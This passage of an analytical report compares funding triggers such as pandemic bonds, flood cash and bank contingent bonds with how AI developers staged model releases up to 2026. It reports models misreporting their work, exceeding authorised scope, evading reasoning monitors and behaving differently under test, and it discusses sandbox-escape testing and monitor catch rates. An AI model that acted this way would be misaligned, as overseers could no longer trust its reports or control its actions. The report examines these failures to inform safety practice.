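The same bonds had already failed to pay out for an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo. By December 2018, confirmed deaths had passed 250, enough to meet the death threshold for a payout of 30 percent of Class B, or $45 million. By June 2019, nearly 1,400 people had died, which would have raised the share to 60 percent. But the contract also required 20 deaths in a second country, and neighbouring Uganda had recorded only a few, so investors lost nothing.

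The trigger arguably worked, because its designers wanted to insure against outbreaks that spread across borders and this outbreak barely did. But for anyone who wanted to stop a deadly epidemic early, it should have paid out. *The devil's in the detail* (Tacheva, Brown and colleagues, 2025) counts the case among the facility's failures and adds that Uganda may have underreported its deaths.

The facility also had a smaller fund of donor money, which a committee could release at its discretion. The fund paid $61.4 million towards the response to two Ebola outbreaks in Congo in 2018 and 2019, within days of each approval. These payments were quicker than those under the automatic trigger, but only because donors had already supplied the cash.

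Better testing of the trigger might have exposed the problem before the sale. Researchers at the London School of Economics compared the criteria with past outbreaks. LSE's *World Bank pandemic financing scheme serves private sector interests* (2019) reports that only two outbreaks since 2006, Rift Valley fever in 2006 and Ebola in 2014–16, would have led to a payout. A buyer who saw that result could have asked whether the donors wanted a scheme that would have paid out only twice in more than a decade.

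A payout that grows in steps is one possible improvement. *Optimal Catastrophe Bond Design and its Applications to Climate Change Risk* (2026) argues against contracts that pay everything at a single threshold, and cites recent World Bank bonds for Mexico ($595 million) and Chile ($350 million) whose payouts rise more gradually with the severity of the disaster. Steps alone would not have helped in Congo, where the Ebola payout already rose with the number of deaths but could still be zero if the condition on a second country was not met.

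### Cash before a flood

Forecast-based finance, which the Red Cross and United Nations agencies use for floods and other extreme weather, releases money based on a prediction, whereas the pandemic bonds paid out only after deaths had been recorded. The agencies agree in advance who will supply the money, what forecast will trigger its release and who will receive it.

In July 2020, the UN's World Food Programme tested a pre-agreed funding trigger along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh. *The Importance of Being Early* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2024) describes the trigger's two stages. The first fired when a 10-day forecast showed more than a 50 percent chance that the river's flow would exceed 100,000 cubic metres per second for three days in a row. The river reaches that level about once in five years. The second fired when a five-day forecast put the water at least 0.85 metres above the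 government's danger level.

The first trigger fired on 4 July 2020, and staff began telephoning households to check their details. The second fired on 11 July and released the cash. WFP sent 4,500 taka (about $53, or two weeks' food for a household) to 23,434 poor households on five dates between 14 and 30 July. On average, the money arrived seven days before the flood peaked locally. In 2019, cash from the same UN emergency fund arrived 100 days after the flood peak. Anticipation Hub's *Generating evidence on the impact of WFP’s anticipatory cash transfers* calls the 2020 payment the fastest in the fund's history.

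If the forecasts are well calibrated, a trigger at 50 percent means that nearly half of the alerts just above that level will be false alarms, in which the flood never reaches the threshold. Alerts at higher probabilities will be wrong less often. A false alarm at the first stage leads to little more than some unnecessary telephone calls. At the second stage, it costs roughly $1.2 million in transfers, but the money still goes to very poor families who can use it. The bigger danger is that a fund with a fixed budget pays out on a false alarm and has nothing left for the next flood.

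To find out whether paying early helped, Pople and colleagues surveyed more than 9,000 households 10 to 12 weeks later. The World Food Programme could pay only through one mobile-money company, so the researchers compared households that had an active account there with similar ones that didn't and therefore received nothing. Children in the paid households were 3.8 percent more likely to have eaten at least three meals the day before. Adults reported 18.7 percent higher life satisfaction. In a later survey of some of the households, those that received cash were 52 percent less likely to recall going a whole day without food during the flood. They had also done more to prepare, such as moving people and animals to safety.

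Five months after the payment, adults in the households that received it were still eating better, but the differences in children's meals and life satisfaction had disappeared as the other households recovered.

The study wasn't a randomised trial, because the agencies considered it unethical to withhold aid by lottery in an emergency. The choice of mobile-money company is a reasonable substitute for random assignment, and the two groups used phones and digital money in similar ways, but they could have differed in ways the survey didn't measure. More importantly, the main comparison is between early cash and no cash, so it can't show how much less the same $53 would have helped if it had arrived 100 days later.

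In a separate exploratory analysis, Pople and colleagues studied timing, using differences in when the cash and the flood reached each place. Each extra day of notice was associated with a larger improvement in adults' food consumption and in a measure of borrowing. The result is plausible, since a family can't use money to evacuate its cattle after the water has risen, but it is weaker evidence than the comparison between cash and no cash. Independent evidence is still scarce. *Effects of anticipatory humanitarian cash assistance* reports that the Bangladesh Red Crescent paid the same sum to nearly 3,800 households before the same flood, and notes that few robust evaluations exist.

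A funding trigger can pay out quickly without relying on a forecast. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, a Caribbean insurance pool announced a payout within hours, because its trigger depended mainly on the earthquake's magnitude, which instruments record as it happens. Like a death count, magnitude is a lagging indicator, but it doesn't take weeks to establish.

### Bonds that absorb a bank's losses

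Contingent convertible bonds pay interest like ordinary bonds until the issuing bank gets into distress. They then either convert into the bank's shares or lose their value, which reduces the bank's debt when it most needs to shed it. *Valuation of contingent convertible catastrophe bonds* (2018) lists four kinds of trigger: accounting figures, market prices, a regulator's decision and combinations of these.

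The usual accounting trigger is based on the ratio of the bank's common equity to its assets, with riskier assets weighted more heavily. A bank with $10 billion of equity and $100 billion of weighted assets has a ratio of 10 percent. If the threshold is 7 percent and the assets stay the same, the bonds convert only after the bank reports $3 billion in losses. Banks usually publish the ratio once a quarter, and a loss affects it only after the bank records the loss in its accounts.

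Managers can also improve such figures without making the bank safer. Lehman Brothers had no convertible bonds, but its court-appointed examiner, Anton Valukas, found that it used an accounting device to move about $50 billion off its balance sheet at the end of the second quarter of 2008, before it failed that September. This reduced its reported net leverage, a measure of how much it relied on borrowing, from 13.9 to 12.1.

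A share price moves within seconds and can reflect losses that the accounts don't yet show. But traders know about the trigger, and they set the price according to what they expect the trigger to do. Suresh Sundaresan and Zhenyu Wang's 2015 paper *On the Design of Contingent Capital with a Market Trigger* analyses this feedback.

When a trigger depends on a share price, investors' expectations can determine whether it is met. Suppose a bank has 100 million shares and $1 billion left after paying every debt except a $400 million bond, which converts into 150 million new shares if the share price falls to $5. If investors expect no conversion, the existing shares are worth $600 million in total, or $6 each, and the bond doesn't convert. If investors expect conversion, the $1 billion is spread over 250 million shares, which makes each worth $4, and the bond does convert.

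The bank's shares could trade at either price with the bank in the same condition, so the trigger can fire just because people expect it to. Bondholders also have a reason to push the price down by selling the shares short. If the trigger fired, they would receive 150 million shares, worth $600 million at $4 each, in place of the $400 million the bank owes them.

Terms that favour shareholders cause the opposite problem, where no share price is consistent with the rule. Suppose the bank has only $880 million left and conversion gives bondholders 40 million shares. Each share is worth $4.80 without conversion, which should set off the trigger, but about $6.29 with conversion, which should not. A bond that loses all its value when triggered creates the same contradiction, because cancelling the debt would raise the share price to $8.80.

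Sundaresan and Wang showed that the share price is certain to settle at a single value only if investors expect conversion to transfer no value between shareholders and bondholders. In the example, bondholders would have to receive 80 million shares, worth exactly $400 million at the $5 trigger. That is hard to arrange when the bond's value keeps changing. A conversion that transfers no value also can't penalise shareholders or managers for taking too much risk, and regulators wanted such bonds partly to impose that penalty.

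### Credit Suisse in March 2023

Credit Suisse's bonds used the accounting ratio, with thresholds of 7 percent or lower. At the end of 2022 the ratio was 14.1 percent, although clients had withdrawn more than 110 billion Swiss francs in the previous three months. On 15 March 2023 the share price fell by about a quarter. That evening the Swiss regulator, FINMA, and the central bank said that Credit Suisse still met its capital and liquidity requirements.

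Four days later, UBS agreed to buy the bank for about 3 billion francs, with government backing, and FINMA ordered Credit Suisse to write off about 16 billion francs of the bonds. FINMA relied on a second trigger in the contracts, a "viability event", which it said had occurred because the government had granted extraordinary support. The ratio measured the bank's capital, so it gave no warning of the immediate danger, which was that clients were withdrawing their money.

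FINMA could act over a weekend because the second trigger left room for judgment. Investors then spent years disputing that judgment, because shareholders had received something and bondholders nothing, although bondholders normally have the stronger claim. In October 2025, a Swiss court ruled that the write-off had no sufficient legal basis, because the bank had enough capital and the government's support concerned its liquidity. FINMA appealed. A regulator's power to override a slow indicator is useful in an emergency, but the contract needs to define clearly which emergencies allow its use.

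### What carries over to AI

The flood scheme depends on records that AI developers don't have. Thirty years of measurements contain only about six one-in-five-year floods, but forecasters can also compare their predictions with the actual flow on every ordinary day. This lets them estimate how often a trigger will be wrong before anyone attaches money to it. No AI model has yet caused a catastrophe that could serve as a test case. If a developer had released 20 similar models without a catastrophe, the true chance of one could still be as high as 14 percent per release, at 95 percent confidence.

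Ritchie and Plant argue that parametric insurance has worked mainly for hurricanes and earthquakes because people have modelled those risks for much longer than pandemics, and because the course of a pandemic depends heavily on human behaviour. AI is closer to pandemics, since the harm from a dangerous model would also depend on what attackers and defenders do. The designers of the pandemic bonds responded to uncertainty by adding conditions, and a funder of AI defences might be tempted to do the same. Each new condition could delay payment, and nobody knows how many false alarms it would prevent, because there is no record to test it against.

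Several features of these schemes would be useful even without a long record. The two-stage trigger in Bangladesh allowed time for slow administrative work before the money was due, and an early part-payment to cyber defenders would do the same. A lender could also advance the money and be repaid by the fund after the formal trigger fires, as Ritchie and Plant suggest the World Bank could do.

Paying in steps would reduce the effect of chance test results on the amount paid. Suppose a funder promises $10 million for cyber defences once a model completes a simulated attack in 5 of 10 runs. A single lucky run could release the whole sum. If the funder instead paid $1 million for each successful run, a lucky run would release only $1 million.

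The flood forecasts also had an advantage that AI indicators often lack, because the trigger could not affect the river. A bank, by contrast, can rearrange its balance sheet before the reporting date, and an AI developer can choose which model to test and when to publish the result.

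## What has decided staged releases of AI models in practice?

AI developers have released models in steps since 2019, but they have rarely used a threshold set in advance to decide when to take the next step. More often, they held a model back as a precaution without proof of danger, reacted to an incident, or judged more generally that the model wasn't ready. In 2026 the US government also began to take part in these decisions. These reasons overlap, since a company with a threshold still has to judge whether a model has crossed it and what to do next.

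### GPT-2, released in four sizes

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continues any text a user types in. It feared that people would use the model to mass-produce spam, abuse and false news, so it published only a small version with 124 million weights. It then released versions with 355 million weights in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November.

Between these steps, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse online and gave outside researchers early access to the larger versions. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text out of 10, and the average ratings were 6.07 for the May version, 6.72 for the August version and 6.91 for the full model. A group at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95 percent of the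 full model's text as machine-written. By November the company had found no strong evidence of misuse, and it published the full model.

Any of these measurements could have served as an indicator, but OpenAI set no threshold for them, so nobody could say beforehand what result would stop the next release. A trigger based on credibility would have put the difficult decision in August instead of November, because the credibility score rose by 0.65 between the May and August versions and by 0.19 after that. Waiting also protected people less as time passed, because in August two researchers from Brown University published their own model of the size that OpenAI was still withholding.

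OpenAI and its former head of policy research, Miles Brundage, later disagreed about the release of GPT-2. In a 2025 post, quoted in Wccftech's *Former OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company*, OpenAI cited GPT-2 as an example of treating a system with "outsized caution" relative to its apparent power. Brundage replied that the release had been incremental, with OpenAI sharing what it learned along the way. According to Fortune (2025), he also thought the post biased the company towards releasing models unless it had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

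The harmless outcome doesn't settle this argument. A developer that holds back every model with more than a 5 percent chance of being dangerous may hold back many harmless ones, and each of those decisions will look too cautious afterwards.

### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

By 2025, both Anthropic and OpenAI had written thresholds for biological risk, but it was hard to tell whether a model had crossed them. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with stronger safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. It could no longer rule out that Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic technical training make a weapon, though it had not established this. It added filters that screen conversations for such help in real time and made the weights harder to steal, partly by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. On the same day, it released the weaker Claude Sonnet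 4 under its ordinary safeguards because it could still rule out the danger for that model.

Two months later, OpenAI took the same approach with ChatGPT agent, which can use a web browser and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated the agent as having High capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

In both cases, the threshold determined which safeguards the company needed, and the company applied them as a precaution. Neither company restricted the model to a small group of customers. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards at both the High and the Critical level, but doesn't require the company to start with fewer users at either level. A company can therefore meet all the requirements attached to its threshold without staging the release.

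### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Anthropic had no relevant threshold, but in April 2026 it severely restricted Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave the model only to approved partners in a programme called Project Glasswing. The programme had roughly 50 partners, including Microsoft, Apple and Google (R&D World, 2026). OpenAI sold its flagship GPT-5.5 much more widely and limited only a special version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to approved security partners.

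Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had similar abilities on the 32-step simulated attack. Even the best result for Mythos Preview, 6 completions in 10 runs against 2 in 10 for GPT-5.5, is weak evidence of a difference in ability. If the eight completions were spread at random across the 20 runs, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in six.

Only OpenAI had a formal threshold for cyberattacks. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic first listed cyberattacks as a possible danger without setting a threshold, then removed the category in February 2026, in the same revision that dropped its pledge to pause development. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating entire attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. The High threshold requires safeguards but doesn't require limiting the number of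 customers, so OpenAI could follow its framework and still sell GPT-5.5 widely.

These cases show that the response attached to a threshold matters as much as the threshold itself, and that a company can be cautious without a threshold. But outsiders can infer little from Anthropic's decision about its next one, because no rule obliges the company to repeat it. Two cases are too few to show that thresholds make companies less careful.

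A shared threshold would have been hard to write because Google DeepMind and OpenAI define theirs differently. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold applies when a model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause severe additional harm. OpenAI's applies when a model has certain skills, regardless of the harm that follows. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could cross OpenAI's High threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

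The restricted stage gave defenders time to repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. In the first month, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser with the model's help, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them high or critical in severity. R&D World reports that the partners together found more than 10,000 serious, previously unknown flaws.

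A developer could use these counts to set a measurable condition for wider access, such as owners having repaired 90 percent of the serious flaws. It would have to define the list of flaws carefully, because each new search adds to it and a better model can find flaws even in a fully repaired browser. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 more high-severity flaws in Firefox, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI limited that model to approved security customers too.

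### The June 2026 order and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

The new models worried officials in Washington, and on 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that asks developers to give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. R&D World reports that the figure was previously 90 days. Participation is voluntary, and whether a model is covered depends on its cyber ability, measured on a classified benchmark.

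A clear advantage of a secret benchmark is that developers can't train a model on its questions. But a developer that doesn't know the test or the threshold can't forecast when its next model will cross the threshold, so it loses much of the time it needs to prepare safeguards. Outsiders can't check the result or tell whether the government applied the same standard to every company. According to R&D World, the order also sets a review period, not a score that a model must achieve before release.

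A 30-day review would take up about 60 percent of the typical time between a leading developer's major releases, and a 90-day review would last nearly two release cycles. The median gap was 49 days in the first part of 2026, compared with about 170 days in 2023, according to a tracker cited by R&D World. Developers can run their own tests during the review, so the actual delay may be much shorter.

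The same month, the US government pulled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within three days of its launch, according to *The AI Model the Government Pulled 3 Days After Launch* (Pritchard, 2026), which also describes parts of the story as contested. A voluntary review before release is an unlikely basis for withdrawing a model afterwards, so a government demand, rather than the order's published procedure, decided this case.

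Withdrawing a model after release is a poor substitute for reviewing it beforehand, because the public already has access in the days before the withdrawal and customers who have started to build on the model lose it without warning. Anthropic continued the product line after the suspension, selling Fable 5.1 and releasing Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

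### Internal pauses and GPT-6 Astra

Incidents have mostly led to pauses inside companies. In July 2026, OpenAI stopped its employees from using a model trained for long tasks after it behaved in ways that the company's existing tests did not cover. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that staff built new tests from those failures, began monitoring the model's whole sequence of actions and gave users more control, then restored limited access. No threshold could have stopped this model in advance, because OpenAI was not measuring the behaviour before it occurred.

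In August, OpenAI began a wider pause in response to both the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that the forthcoming Astra model might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. It also stopped using its most capable models in research systems for any work that could run code or reach the internet, then allowed such work to resume case by case.

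OpenAI concluded on 7 August that Astra might be Critical and immediately applied its strictest controls, including the 30-minute rule for alerts. Some of Astra's training and testing already met the new standard. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that a significant number of other jobs had to wait until staff moved them to more secure systems, with priority given to safety and alignment work. This decision comes closest to a working trigger of all those discussed here. OpenAI had written the threshold in advance, and it responded as soon as it thought the model might have crossed it. Each job could resume when its environment met a stated standard, although OpenAI had raised that standard only after the incident.

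OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, describes it as the company's first model at the Critical level. A limited set of organisations got access first. Hall (2026), in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Business customers and subscribers to the $100 and $200 Pro plans began to get access a day later. OpenAI planned to include its remaining paying subscribers within days.

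GPT-2's steps were about three months apart, which gave researchers time to study each version. A one-day step can reveal a technical fault but is too short to show how people misuse a model. The longer-lasting restriction on Astra limited access to its abilities. OpenAI said it would reserve the model's full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

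OpenAI justified the wider release partly by comparing Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Horne reports that Astra resists jailbreaks better than Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports results from a test based on the Hugging Face incident. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task that may lead it to go beyond its permitted target. Sol did so in 48 percent of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra in 0 percent.

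That is a large improvement on a relevant measure, but a result of 0 percent means little unless the number of runs was large. A more capable model also needs better safeguards just to keep the risk constant. If each successful jailbreak of Astra could do four times as much damage as one of Sol, halving the number of successful jailbreaks would still leave twice the risk.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, less than four weeks after that launch, OpenAI announced that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). According to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by the blogger Zvi, the new model was dishonest about its own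 actions more often than GPT-6 Astra. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

Jain described a trade-off between staying within limits and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. A model that abandons every hard task could easily meet a threshold on exceeding limits, so a useful trigger would also need a threshold for how much work the model completes.

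OpenAI had test results for GPT-6.1 Astra but no published threshold to compare them with. The thresholds in its framework cover dangerous abilities, not the model behaviour that Jain's "bar" concerns. OpenAI instead used general judgement informed by alignment tests, largely comparing the model with its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. An outsider can't tell how much worse than GPT-6 Astra a model has to be before OpenAI withholds it.

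OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as a normal business one, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. That is plausible, since customers don't want an assistant that misreports its work. But it limits what the case shows about OpenAI's restraint, because safety and commercial interest both favored the decision. The company also had a flagship model less than a month old and hoped to reuse the underlying model for further training. A harder test would be a model that customers love but that fails a safety threshold.

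### What OpenAI's safety cases require

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published at the same time, proposes a more formal procedure in which developers complete structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, meaning a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI calls the safety case an aspiration because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is harder to predict than an aircraft's or a reactor's.

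The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. They would therefore not have governed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra even if they had been in force.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes how OpenAI reviews the safety of its training runs. After the training team writes a safety case, another member looks for weaknesses in it and writes a dissent with an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company starts a plan to pause every affected run.

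Some of these requirements would make good indicators, but meeting others only shows that people followed a procedure. The table lists possible measurements for checking each requirement.

| Requirement | Possible measurement | What the measurement misses |
|---|---|---|
| Block a run if the model recognises tests too often | Share of tests in which its reasoning mentions being tested | Recognition that doesn't appear in the reasoning |
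| Monitoring catches known kinds of misbehaviour | Share of planted examples that the monitors catch | Kinds of misbehaviour nobody has planted |
| A run pauses if staff don't acknowledge a priority alert in time | Minutes from alert to acknowledgement | Whether staff made the right decision |
| The sandbox withstands attacks by the company's own models | Number of escapes and time spent looking for them | Escapes that testers failed to find |
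| Records of agents' actions are tamper-proof | A technical inspection | Whether anyone reads the records |
| A colleague writes a dissent and no leader vetoes the run | Whether each step took place | Quality of the argument |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | No agreed measure | Nearly everything depends on judgement |

Alert times are the easiest of these to turn into a trigger, because everyone who measures them should get the same result. The share of planted examples caught is nearly as good, if the sample is large enough. If monitors catch all 300 planted examples, the company can be 95 percent confident that they miss no more than about 1 percent of such cases, but it can't tell from this how often they miss other kinds of misbehaviour.

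Zvi considers the guidelines a great improvement on current practice but doubts that they would make an adequate case for a sufficiently advanced model. He worries that they rely on listing risks one by one, which leaves out any risk nobody thought of. He also wants OpenAI to count an attempt at misconduct as an incident even if a safeguard stops it or the model abandons it. This would make the incident count more of a leading indicator, because failed attempts can reveal a problem before an attempt succeeds.

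### Reviews between stages

In November, OpenAI described how the safeguards it relies on change as a model moves from research to internal use to public release. During research, it depends mainly on sealed environments and monitoring, because it doesn't yet know how the model will behave. It has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, cross security boundaries or contact agents that should be isolated from them. Once employees or customers use the model for real work, sealing it off is no longer practical, so the model's own behaviour and the controls around it matter more.

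At each stage, staff assess whether the protections together are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can reach. The Safety Advisory Group may review their assessment. Individual protections can be measurable, but deciding whether the combination is sufficient takes judgement.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company doesn't rely on fixed test scores alone because the tests cover only known failures and a model may act differently in them than in real use. The company also uses observations from training and internal use, controlled experiments, and AI agents that search for ways to make a model misbehave. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. An absolute threshold on the test score would have made these models look worse than they were. Still,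 the models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use.

This gives some support to comparing a new model with its predecessor, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, since the ranking of models held up better than the exact rates. But if each model may be slightly worse than the last, several acceptable steps can add up to a large decline, so the comparison also needs a fixed reference model or a minimum score. OpenAI has also agreed to let four outside evaluators examine its models and safeguards, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

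OpenAI acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases. GPT-6.2 Astra, the next flagship it released to the public after GPT-6 Astra, came 75 days later, about 50% longer than the median interval of 49 days earlier in the year. This is consistent with the company's account, but one interval can't establish a trend.

### Releases in November 2026

TecAdmin lists eight major models released between 9 and 18 November. Only Claude Mythos 5.2 was restricted to verified organisations. It is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which anyone can use, but it has fewer safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic sells it at the same price as Fable 5.2 to organisations that pass one of its verification programmes, and to some business customers through a security product.

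This kind of staging depends on the customer rather than on time. Each group gets a version with different safeguards from the first day, so a model doesn't have to move from a small group to a larger one. Developers then mainly need to measure how often the wrong person passes verification. Capability tests don't measure this, but a developer could test it by sending in fake applicants.

OpenAI made a similar division with GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. According to the system card, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI planned to give the settings with fewer refusals on cybersecurity only to a small, separately approved group. The model met the Critical threshold for cyberattacks and the High threshold for biology. It was also OpenAI's first publicly released model to meet the High threshold for AI self-improvement, which in the 2025 framework means helping each researcher about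 as much as a strong mid-career engineer would. OpenAI responded with what it called its strongest safeguards yet.

OpenAI's own biological tests showed little progress since GPT-6 Astra, but an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. OpenAI has begun to prepare for a model at the Critical biological level by working through four scenarios in detail. This is a sensible use of a buffer when evaluators disagree about how close the threshold is.

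GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning. Dishonest reporting was one of OpenAI's two reasons for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra seven weeks earlier. The decline may have been much smaller this time and the safeguards stronger, but OpenAI published no threshold, so outsiders can't check whether it held both models to the same standard.

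Thirteen days after this release, OpenAI proposed that the industry adopt limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Such a rule would have made GPT-6.2 Astra's ability to evade monitoring central to the decision to release it. OpenAI argued that common standards would let a developer be cautious without losing ground to rivals, and cited the cost of its own pause in September.

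OpenAI also suggested using perplexity, alongside other evaluations, to set common benchmarks. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. For a text of N tokens, where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, it is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of ln pᵢ)

If a model gives each correct token a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Developers can easily measure perplexity during training, long before they could run a human trial.

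As an indicator of danger, perplexity has much the same weakness as training compute, because it reflects general ability and doesn't measure whether a model will exceed its instructions. Perplexity figures are comparable only if every company uses the same text and adjusts for differences in how models divide it into tokens, and a model that has seen the text in training will score too well. Reinforcement learning can also make a model far better at difficult tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text. Perplexity could help decide which models need a monitoring test, but release would have to depend on the result of that test.

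### The cases compared

| Case | What happened | What decided it | Role of a pre-set threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI published four sizes over nine months | Precaution, then general judgement | None |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic released it with stronger safeguards | Precaution | Anthropic couldn't rule out a crossing |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards | Precaution | OpenAI couldn't rule out a crossing |
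| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic gave it to roughly 50 partners | General judgement and precaution | Anthropic had no cyber threshold |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | OpenAI sold it widely and restricted a cyber version | General judgement within a framework | The cyber threshold required safeguards, not fewer users |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | The US government pulled it after three days | Government demand | No published threshold |
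| OpenAI's long-task model, July 2026 | OpenAI paused internal use, then restored it in part | Incident | None for the behaviour in question |
| GPT-6 Astra, August–September 2026 | OpenAI tightened internal controls, then released it over several days with limits on cyber use | Pre-set threshold and an incident for the controls; general judgement for the release | Critical cyber level |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI withheld it | General judgement, based on alignment tests | No published alignment threshold |
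| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Anthropic sold one version to everyone and one to verified customers | Precaution, through customer checks | No cyber threshold in the February 2026 policy |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards and restricted its most permissive cyber settings | Pre-set thresholds for the safeguards; general judgement for the release | Critical in cyber, High in biology and self-improvement |

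## How can money be made conditional on safety?

Holding back a tranche of funding gives the recipient a reason to keep its safety promises only if the tranche is worth more than the cost of complying.

### What a held-back payment is worth

Suppose a funder promises an institution $100 million. It pays $40 million at once and holds back a tranche of $60 million until the institution passes a safety test. An institution that complies with the agreed safety measures passes 90 percent of the time. One that doesn't comply still passes 30 percent of the time, because the test is imperfect. Compliance therefore raises the expected payment from the tranche from $18 million to $54 million:

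value of the condition = (0.90 − 0.30) × $60 million = $36 million

If compliance costs $30 million, the institution gains by complying. If it costs $40 million, an institution that cares only about money will ignore the condition and hope to pass the test anyway. The funder will then pay an average of $58 million, made up of the first $40 million and an average of $18 million more, and get no safety in return.

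The funder can strengthen the condition by holding back more money. Holding back the full $100 million would make the condition worth $60 million, but the institution would have nothing to work with in the meantime. The funder could instead use a better test. If non-compliant institutions passed only 10 percent of the time, holding back the same $60 million tranche would make the condition worth $48 million.

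Delay weakens the condition, because an institution that needs money now values a later payment less. At a discount rate of 15 percent a year, each year of waiting divides the payment's present value by 1.15. If the indicator reports three years late, the condition is worth:

$36 million / 1.15³ = about $24 million

Safety measures costing $30 million would then no longer pay for themselves. A slow test has to be much more accurate to make up for the delay. Suppose a slow test passes 95 percent of compliant institutions and 10 percent of non-compliant ones. The condition would be worth $51 million if the result were immediate, but after a three-year wait it is worth about $34 million, slightly less than with the cruder test and no delay. The two tests are worth the same if the slow one takes about two and a half years. A funder might still prefer the slow test because far fewer non-compliant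 institutions would receive the tranche.

These figures assume that the recipient can't get the money elsewhere and that the funder will really withhold it. Both assumptions often fail in AI.

### What large AI investments depend on

The largest conditional payments in AI depend on commercial success or corporate events.

| Investor and developer | First payment | Later payment | Reported condition for the later payment |
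|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank and OpenAI, 2025 | $10 billion | Up to $30 billion | OpenAI's restructuring, without which the later payment fell to $10 billion |
| Amazon and OpenAI, 2026 | $15 billion | $35 billion | A stock listing or an undisclosed milestone |
| Amazon and Anthropic, 2026 | $5 billion | Up to $20 billion | "Certain commercial milestones" |
| Google and Anthropic, 2026 | $10 billion | $30 billion | Performance targets |

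Amazon's deal with OpenAI is the best documented, because Amazon had to file the terms with the US securities regulator. According to Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), the company had to pay the $35 billion once OpenAI met "specified milestones" or listed its shares in the United States, whichever came first. The filing doesn't disclose the milestones. Two days before the deal, *Amazon's $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI* (Muppidi, Gardizy and Holmes) reported that one milestone might be reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined level at which AI matches human abilities.

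Sam Altman's remark that OpenAI was not making new deals "that stop when AGI gets reached" doesn't settle whether the milestone was AGI. GeekWire took the remark as a sign that it wasn't, but a deal can make a payment due at AGI without ending there. If the milestone was AGI, the contract rewarded OpenAI for reaching a level of ability that many safety researchers regard as a reason for more caution.

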